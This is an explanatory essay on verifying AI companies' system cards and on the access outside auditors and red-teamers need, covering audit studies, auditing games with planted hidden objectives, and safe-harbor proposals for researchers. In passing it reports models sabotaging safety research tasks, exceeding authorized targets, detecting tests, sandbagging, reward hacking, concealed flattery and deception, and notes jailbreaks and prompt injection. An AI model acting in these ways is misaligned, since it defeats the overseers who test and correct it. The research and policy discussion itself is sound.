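# Can outsiders verify an AI company's system card? The case for external audit access

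## What outsiders can and cannot check in a system card

A system card is a report that an AI company publishes about its own model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google all publish them, usually around the time a new model comes out. Company staff write the card, run most of the tests in it and decide what to include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September, has sections on training data, health advice, deception, dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. A few of its pages cover tests by two outside groups, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research.

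Governments, customers and researchers read system cards because they often have little other information. Whether they can confirm a claim in one depends largely on what kind of claim it is.

### Three claims about one family of models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. It published a system card with each release. Three claims about these models show how much a reader can check.

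Outsiders can most easily check a score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Mythos 5 scored 64.5%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning across many disciplines, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's June card. The benchmark's makers have published questions, and anyone can buy access to Fable, the version with stricter safeguards. The current Fable costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). So a reader with some money and programming skill can run the test. Getting the same score is harder, because the tester has to know which tools the model had, how long Anthropic let it reason, how the grading worked and what happened when the model declined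 a question.

When outside groups tested Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards refused some benchmark questions, and in some runs an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam and scored 53%. Anthropic reported scores of 59% without tools and 64.5% with them for Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards. Some of the gap presumably comes from refusals and some may come from settings, but outsiders can't tell how much comes from each. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the tests' private questions.

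Even a perfect match would show only that the score is right. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), suggests asking what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as "designed to tackle the most daunting technical challenges". Exam questions are weak evidence for that claim, even if the model answers them well.

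The second claim comes from an internal test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the November card, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

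A reader can check whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from these figures. Mowshowitz does so and agrees that the model stays below the company's next biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic does not make clear what higher number would have crossed it. To check the 15-day figure itself, a reader would need the task instructions, the submissions and the graders' notes. Another team could run its own version of the test if Anthropic approved the team for access to Mythos. With different participants and graders, it would probably get a different number, and nobody could tell which was wrong. The low feasibility scores are little evidence of candor, because a company hopes for weak results on a test of dangerous capability before a release.

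Anthropic's third claim is that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) of September 1 had described the previous pair as two configurations of one model. A reader can ask Fable about dangerous pathogens and see it refuse. This is black-box access, which means the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. The refusals show that a safeguard exists and works on those prompts, but they don't show how well it works on untested prompts or whether Fable and Mythos share one set of weights (the numbers that training produces).

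Outsiders cannot check some statements about safeguards by prompting the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption for GPT-6 Astra. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, and no prompt to Astra will reveal whether OpenAI encrypts those copies. Checking that requires someone to inspect the servers, or at least the records.

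Statements about training are just as hard to check, and they affect how much the test results mean. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. If OpenAI had trained Astra on situations much like the test, that result would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. The original card's section on data and training is short, starting on page 6 with the next section starting on page 7. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training and how one test, apparently this one, related to training. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The revision helps, but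 readers still have to take it on trust.

Disclosure laws do not remove the difficulty of checking companies' claims. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes an "enforcement gap" in rules about training data, where legislators require disclosure but too little is done to ensure that companies comply.

### The argument for outside scrutiny

The general case for external scrutiny predates all of these cards. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) treat governing AI as partly a problem of information. Users choosing products, campaigners pressing for standards and legislators writing rules all need to know what a model can do, whether it reliably acts as its users and developers intend, and how it affects the world. Anderljung and colleagues find it hard to imagine how a society could keep medicines, aircraft or nuclear plants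 safe without reliable information about them, and they see AI the same way. They accept that developers' own risk assessments are valuable, but they give two reasons not to base policy on those assessments alone.

Developers might misrepresent what they know. Anderljung and colleagues expect AI developers to face incentives similar to those of tobacco companies, which had data on the harm their products did, concealed it and made fraudulent claims about safety for roughly fifty years. They do not accuse any AI company of having acted on these incentives, and the comparison is not evidence that any has. *Don't Trust the Process* (2026) adds that a race between companies increases the temptation to overstate, and that restricting outside access, which companies commonly justify by trade secrets, privacy or security, makes overstating easier.

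The other reason is that a company can miss flaws without being dishonest. It may have an incentive not to look for them, and even a company that looks hard will miss some, because the space of possible behaviors is vast and nobody understands the inner workings of these models well. This seems the stronger of the two arguments, since it applies even to a company acting in complete good faith. A card could be accurate in every sentence and still omit the most serious flaw because no one at the company thought to look for it. Checking the card's claims one by one would not reveal that flaw.

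The remedy in the paper is external scrutiny: evaluation of an AI system by people its developer does not employ, through audits, research or red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws). The authors set six requirements for it:

- Access: outsiders need the model, versions of it without the safety training, and information about how the company developed it and how people use it.
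- Searching attitude: they have to hunt for unknown problems, because a developer can game a fixed set of tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions.
- Proportionality: the riskier the model, the closer the scrutiny.
- Independence: the developer gives up some control over who does the work, who pays, what they examine and whom they tell.
- Resources: the work takes time, money and computing power.
- Expertise: no single team knows enough, and only a few government bodies may have the necessary knowledge of, say, biological weapons.

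External auditors failed to uncover and report fraud at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Anderljung and colleagues attribute this failure to formulaic standards, an oversight committee short of expertise and resources, and auditors who lacked independence from management and had reasons not to criticize it. Most of the six requirements address one of these faults. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that bad scrutiny could be worse than none if it creates a false sense of security. They give access special attention when discussing independence, because whoever decides what outsiders may see can, in practice, veto the whole exercise.

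They recommended at least six months of external scrutiny or red teaming before deployment for the leading models of 2023, about as long as GPT-4's evaluations had lasted. That advice no longer fits the pace of releases. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in the five months between June 9 and November 9, 2026.

None of this is a finding about system cards. Anderljung and colleagues mention them only in an appendix, as one place where developers publish information such as internal test results and the amount of computing used in training. The 2024 papers that argue for deeper access for auditors, and for legal protection for independent testers, concern developers' information and audits in general and do not call system cards unverifiable. The direct evidence on whether system cards can be verified dates from 2026.

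### Counting the checkable claims

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined whether readers could validate claims in AI companies' public disclosures using only the information released with them. It scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context in which the company ran the evaluation.

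Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the figure depends on the rubric Chaudhury designed for it. A more lenient rubric would pass more claims. The sample is also small. Even if the 61 claims had been drawn at random from all such claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33% because of sampling error alone.

A larger audit also found that most claims fell short of its top rating. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026) graded 412 claims on a three-point scale, drawing them from 68 model cards (documentation that developers post with their models) on the sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Mahule judged 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two audits' percentages should not be averaged or ranked, because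 these documents differ from the big companies' system cards and "well supported" is a different standard from "directly verifiable".

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers judged the documentation and did not test the models. They could hardly have done so when the summary came out, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on configurations that the company does not offer to the public.

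Simula also criticized the card for reporting setbacks with little emphasis beneath a reassuring headline. In the card, Anthropic reported the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Defenses against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, had also weakened, as had the handling of self-harm risks. The researchers also objected to a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider who reruns a benchmark and gets a lower score may not know whether the safeguard was active.

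Simula found similar limits on reproducibility in OpenAI's and Google's cards, and comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It rated Anthropic ahead of both on comparisons with competitors' models and on disclosing contamination (the leaking of test questions into training data). However, Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

### What an uncheckable claim is still worth

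A claim can fail Chaudhury's rubric and still be true. For example, the estimate of 15 working days may exactly match what the graders wrote down. The audit measured whether readers can check the claims, so its finding that 21% were verifiable does not mean that the other 79% are false or even doubtful.

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) offers a qualified defense of system cards. It grants that they do not verify a model's safety by themselves, but argues that they are useful because they put certain claims where others can inspect them. For example, the Simula researchers found the gap between headline and results by reading results that Anthropic itself had published. They could not have found it if the company had published no card. Critics who treat a flawed card more harshly than a missing one therefore give companies a reason not to publish.

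A false statement in a system card carries some risk for the company even if no reader can test it when the card is published. Three lawyers, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that anyone may now compare the disclosures required by new state laws with what a company tells investors, customers and the public, and that a mismatch can lead to lawsuits and attention from regulators. They are writing about mandatory disclosures, but a system card is also a public statement.

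Small errors also become public. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card two days after publishing it, and the changelog in the company's *System Card* (2026) lists the changes. One concerned Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. The first version listed "max effort" as Fable 5's best setting, but the correct setting was "high effort". Anyone trying to reproduce the best result from the original text would have used the wrong setting.

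Better reporting would fix much of this. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at the failures in the audit, and a company could often repair two of the three main ones, vague wording and incomplete procedures, by writing more. It could list the tools, the reasoning limit, the grading method and the treatment of refusals next to every score, mostly without revealing anything a competitor could use. More writing would not fix the third, missing access, because readers still could not see the biology submissions, the training records or the encrypted checkpoints. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026), which examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta along with their governance frameworks, observes that cards make a model publicly answerable even when the evidence that matters most for the decision stays inside the company. To check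 that evidence, outsiders need deeper access to the model, access to the company's records or permission to work on its premises.

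## How much access to the model an auditor needs

Most outside auditors of leading AI models have had only black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is too little. As far as they could tell from public information, every external audit of a leading model up to then had been black-box. Three of the researchers worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies and would benefit from deeper access, though that doesn't affect whether their argument is sound.

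Access had not improved much two years later. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that anything deeper than black-box access was "currently highly limited" and depended on the developer's discretion. Competition has also made companies more secretive about their data and designs, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

### Four kinds of access

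Casper and colleagues take three terms from software testing and add "outside-the-box" for information about how a company built and deployed a system.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Fixed sets of questions; attempts by people or programs to provoke a failure, using only the outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words | Searches for failures that use those probabilities as a guide |
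| White-box | The weights, the internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Searches guided by the model's internals; study of its inner mechanisms; further training to bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results | Reviews of data and methods; tests aimed at gaps in the company's own testing |

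White-box access includes everything that black-box and grey-box access provide. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor could read every training record without being able to prompt the model.

### What queries cannot show

An auditor can prove that a model has a flaw by querying it, for example by asking for help with a crime and receiving that help. But queries cannot rule out other flaws, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try.

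Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, this result would occur only about 5% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a product that handles a million such prompts a day could still fail hundreds of times a day. The estimate also doesn't cover prompts unlike those in the sample, such as one an attacker has carefully worded to cause a failure, or one containing a trigger that someone has hidden in the training data. Similarly, an outsider prompting GPT-6 Astra might show that it sometimes goes beyond its authorized target, but could not show that it never does.

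Casper and colleagues illustrate the alternative with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' biases. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only hold many conversations and compare the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also record the model's internal activity during those conversations and train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, to predict the user's politics from it. If the classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, the model's internal activity probably doesn't contain the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence against sycophancy than even-handed answers alone.

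The example is less useful if the classifier succeeds, because the auditor then learns that the model encodes the user's politics, but not that this changes its answers. A classifier might also fail only because it was too weak or was applied to the wrong part of the model. Casper and colleagues accept that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that thorough analysis of large models was still an open problem.

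White-box access also has uses that need less interpretation. Auditors can calculate which changes to an input push the model toward a failure, instead of guessing. They can also train the model further to see which abilities its safety training left in place. Companies teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models often keep the underlying ability, and researchers have almost entirely undone this training by training models further on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does this under controlled conditions learns what someone who stole the weights could get from the model.

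Auditors can also examine the parts of a system separately. A black-box tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter around it. An auditor with the weights of both Fable and Mythos could compare them to check Anthropic's claim that they are the same model.

### What the company's records add

Internal test results show auditors where the company has already looked, so they can look elsewhere. Code saves them time, because developers may have spent weeks finding settings that work for further training. Details of the training method can suggest what to test. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers came mostly from one group, the model may have picked up that group's biases. Training data can reveal problems directly. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material earlier users had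 overlooked.

Auditors need records more than model weights to check many of the system card claims that outsiders can't verify, such as Anthropic's 15-day estimate in biology. For example, they need dated files to find out whether OpenAI built a test before or after training a model.

### The risk of leaks

Companies object that deep access could expose trade secrets or the model itself, and a stolen model could endanger the public as well as the company. Casper and colleagues offer three answers.

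One option is remote access, in which the auditor runs white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and then submits them to run on the real one. But some internal measurements would let a clever auditor reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure enough.

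Another way to give auditors access is a secure room at the company, where they can work with the full model but cannot take it away. Nuclear inspection is a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit facilities in person.

The remaining safeguard against leaks is legal. Financial auditors see sensitive information under confidentiality clauses, written terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest, and US regulators enforce some of these duties. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since rivals regularly try to hire them. They are less sure that companies could, without supporting laws, hold visiting auditors to the same precautions as staff.

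These measures seem able to reduce the risk to a level companies already tolerate. But companies would still have another reason to refuse access, since an auditor might find weak performance or careless risk management and expose them to embarrassment or lawsuits.

### The case for black-box access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, though not always enough. It weighs what an auditor needs against trade secrets, privacy, security and the auditor's own limited resources, and compares access to the finished model with access to the materials behind it. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices, so none of these on its own can establish how the finished system behaves.

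Facebook's News Feed is one of their examples. Around 2017, one of its formulas gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. An auditor who saw the formula might have asked the company to justify it, but would have had to test the feed to learn what it showed people.

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. They see four advantages in the crash test:

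- It reveals little about trade secrets or private data.
- Auditors can try situations that have not yet arisen, including before release.
- The same test works on different systems, even after a company changes its design.
- AI suits it. A hiring manager can put on a show for an auditor, but a program can answer endless queries, and Cen and Alur consider its answers faithful to its behavior in practice.

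The claim about faithful answers now looks doubtful. Some models detect when someone is testing them, and a dishonest company could alter the answers it sends to an auditor. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as unfinished work, and they accept that black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

The paper treats an audit as a statistical test to decide how much further access it needs. Let *g(f)* measure how far a system *f* exceeds some limit, so the system complies when *g(f)* ≤ 0. For example, if a hiring tool may select two groups at rates that differ by at most *η*, then *g(f)* = |rate₁ − rate₂| − *η*. An auditor who presumes compliance must collect enough evidence to overturn that presumption, so the company does best by handing over very little. If the auditor presumes a violation, the company has to supply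 the evidence. Readers of system cards usually can't require a company to supply that evidence, so it loses little by leaving things out.

### Measuring what access buys

Sarah Cen returned to the question in November 2026 with two other researchers in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They trained small neural networks called probes to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which stood in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

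The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and larger probes each reduced the error by up to 0.10, while more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined only by outputs. An auditor checking a company's claim about equal treatment may do better to ask for more queries than for the weights.

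For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In the manipulation task, a developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Probes with black-box access, which saw only the final prediction, were useless and stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power they had. The researchers had chosen false responses that looked plausible, which nearly guaranteed this result. Giving probes the raw score behind the prediction as well, and then the model's internal layers, raised the average to roughly 0.7. A company willing to falsify outputs might also falsify internal activity, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder.

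Lie detection is closer to what a system card reports. The probes judged replies from four open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download), some of which had been told to deceive. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's hidden layers, the stages of processing between input and output, probes scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.92, so access to one layer more than made up for having one-thirtieth of the data. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. Nearly all of the benefit of internal access came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average.

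Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. With full access and the maximum data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data often slightly lowered the scores on new kinds of lie, and for some kinds so did more access. The probes may have learned to spot traces of an instruction to lie rather than lying itself. An auditor examining a new model doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably more relevant than 0.99.

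These results are evidence that an extra layer of access doesn't always help an auditor, but they don't translate directly into rules for auditing a frontier model. The fairness and manipulation tasks used small classifiers with five input features, and the lie-detection task used four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters and a benchmark dataset. Better probes might also get more from the same resources. The auditors only read the models' internal activity. They did not retrain the models, search for attacks or inspect training data, and Casper and colleagues want deeper access in large part so that auditors can do these things.

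### Searching for a planted flaw

Auditing games test a wider range of methods. Researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API, the interface through which customers' programs query a model, did not.

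That result fits Casper and colleagues' thesis, but four teams is a very small sample. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. And when a winning team had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell from the game how much each one helped.

Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built a larger test with less encouraging results for white-box methods. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examine them. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tools, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to between 52% and 58%, higher than with any white-box tool.

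One hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it and none of the white-box tools helped, but one black-box tool found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Another hidden behavior was skepticism toward AI regulation. In one version of that model, a tool for reading internal features raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8, and two black-box tools raised it to 15. On the models that were trained hardest not to confess and saw no written descriptions of the behavior in training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

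Auditors may still need white-box access. The investigator often got a useful clue from the model's internals but failed to interpret it, and a more capable investigator might succeed. All the main results come from versions of a single base model with artificially planted behaviors. The best black-box tools also relied on controls that an ordinary chat window lacks, such as having the model continue raw text, and a company offering black-box access might not allow them. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

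### Access levels for the European code

European rules now call for companies to give outside evaluators suitable access, but don't define exactly what counts as suitable. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

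Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels and match them to standards in the Code:

- **AL1, "best practice":** black-box access and minimal information. Evaluators can also use versions without safety training, read the model's written reasoning and switch off filters, so even this is more than a customer gets.
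- **AL2, "the state of the art":** grey-box access and substantial information, including word probabilities and detailed accounts of the company's test methods. Charnock and colleagues also put training on the evaluator's own data here, whereas Casper and colleagues treat further training as white-box.
- **AL3, "more innovative":** white-box access and comprehensive information, including full internal reports and test transcripts.

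Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 access today. They consider AL3 beyond current practice because, as of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They would reserve AL3 for large jumps in capability where a release decision depends on the evaluation, or for cases where privacy-preserving tools make it safe.

Charnock and colleagues matched these levels to the Code using their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. The Code's appendices give some reason to do so. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), their examples of adequate access include a model's internal activations and gradients (measures of how its output responds to small changes). Charnock and colleagues put full access to both at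 AL3. A company that followed their scale could therefore offer AL1, call it best practice and withhold things that the Code gives as examples of adequate access. The Code also lets companies do without outside evaluators if they have shown that a model is as safe as an existing one, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

Time may be the more immediate constraint. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, Charnock and colleagues report, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week they can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can hardly build new tests, repeat failed ones or read through a company's records. More access would therefore help them less than it would if they had more time.

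## Protecting researchers who test models without an invitation

Charnock and colleagues propose access levels for evaluators whom a company has agreed to admit. Many other people find flaws by testing the public product without asking the company first. Their tests often break the company's rules, and the company can then close their accounts or sue them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow set rules. Security researchers call such a promise a safe harbor.

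### Rules against testing

A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models, and its terms of service let it enforce that list by closing accounts or going to court. In early 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited common methods of safety research, such as jailbreaking. Companies have good reason to forbid criminals from using these methods, but a researcher has to make the same requests as a criminal to find out whether a model will explain how to build a weapon.

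Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many cases there were or what the researchers had done. Their evidence about the wider effects comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. Some researchers waited for others to go first, chose tamer topics or shared their results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues point out that their sample omits anyone who had given up on such research. That could make the problem look smaller than it was, although people campaigning for a change might also remember the worst cases best.

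The paper describes one case openly. Reid Southen, a film concept artist and one of the paper's authors, found that Midjourney's image generator produced images very close to a well-known still from *Joker*, and then got similar results for other films. *An artist fights back*, by the AI writer Gary Marcus, says Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped the account's history the same day. Marcus then investigated with Southen, and their IEEE Spectrum article, *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, reports that Midjourney banned them three times.

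According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney suspended accounts without warning, explanation or refund, and the cost of repeated suspensions soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. The company added a warning to its terms for anyone who knowingly infringed intellectual property at its expense: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". All of this comes from the people Midjourney banned and their co-authors, but the wording of the terms was public.

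The paper also compares seven companies' policies as they stood in early 2024:

| Company | Legal protection for testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users a reason | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
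| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No safe harbor, but allows stress tests if users report harmful outputs immediately | No | No | No |

"Security research" here means work on conventional problems such as break-ins to other people's accounts. The protection usually didn't cover someone who got a model to produce hate speech. The right to appeal doesn't seem to have protected researchers much either, since Midjourney had an appeals process and still suspended the most researchers.

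### Why company programs are not a substitute

Some companies ran access programs for researchers, invited outsiders to test models before release or published reports on their own red teaming. Longpre and colleagues welcome these efforts but don't think they can replace independent testing, mainly because the company chooses who takes part. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its programs, and some applicants never heard back. Longpre and colleagues accept that a backlog may explain some of the unanswered applications, but a company that can ignore applications without explanation can also keep out its critics. The companies' own red-teaming reports have the same weaknesses as system cards.

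Invited testers will also miss things. After GPT-4's release, outside researchers found they could get past its safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. A company's own team is unlikely to cover all the languages and circumstances of hundreds of millions of users.

### The two promises

The legal safe harbor covers lawsuits under two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or beyond what it authorized. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses technical protections on copyrighted work. Under the proposal, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

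Companies had used both laws against security researchers. In the paper's closest example from AI, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

A company cannot promise researchers that they won't be prosecuted. Some violations of each law are crimes, and in some places generating certain images is illegal, whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues ask governments to deal with this, and cite a 2022 US Justice Department policy against charging people for good-faith security research.

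The technical safe harbor is about accounts, because a researcher whom nobody sues can still lose access to the model. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways of providing it:

- **Review in advance.** Universities or nonprofits would approve researchers, give them access through traceable keys and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. A company could undermine this by accepting only a few friendly partners.
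- **Review after a suspension.** Researchers would register their plans beforehand. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the violations fitted the plan and whether the researcher had followed the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with a deadline of, say, 30 days.

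The second version would not have helped Southen, who was not affiliated with a research institution and had not registered a plan before noticing the *Joker* picture. It would generally not help other people who find a flaw by accident in ordinary use either.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting them or harming their users, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so the company could fix the problem first. If they came across other people's data, they would stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

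Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgment for themselves. A company embarrassed by a finding could then decide that the researcher acted in bad faith, and a researcher who foresees this has little reason to rely on the company's promise. Under the proposal, a company could still accuse a researcher of bad faith, but the researcher could respond in court or before an independent reviewer.

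### Could malicious users hide behind it?

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals couldn't gain a safe harbor's protection just by claiming to be researchers, because protection depends on their conduct, which someone else judges afterwards. A person who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt someone would have broken the rules and get no protection, and anything already illegal would stay illegal.

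Judging good faith after the fact works well for lawsuits, since courts judge conduct afterwards anyway, but it works less well for decisions about account access. If a company leaves an account open while its owner extracts instructions for making a pathogen, a later finding of bad faith won't get the instructions back. Registration reduces that risk by limiting the exemption to named people at known institutions, but protection then depends on who the researchers are as well as what they do.

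The registration scheme could be manageable even for a company that bans millions of accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*, and no staff could review that many by hand. Under the scheme, they would need to review only the few that belong to registered researchers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the balance between benefit and misuse needs more empirical study.

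### The copyright ruling

OpenAI saw a draft of the paper before publication and responded in late January 2024 by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues judged this the closest any of the seven companies had come to a full legal safe harbor, though they found its scope unclear. On its vulnerability disclosure page, as of June 2026, OpenAI invites good-faith research and refers readers to the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting flaws, but the page itself has no safe-harbor wording.

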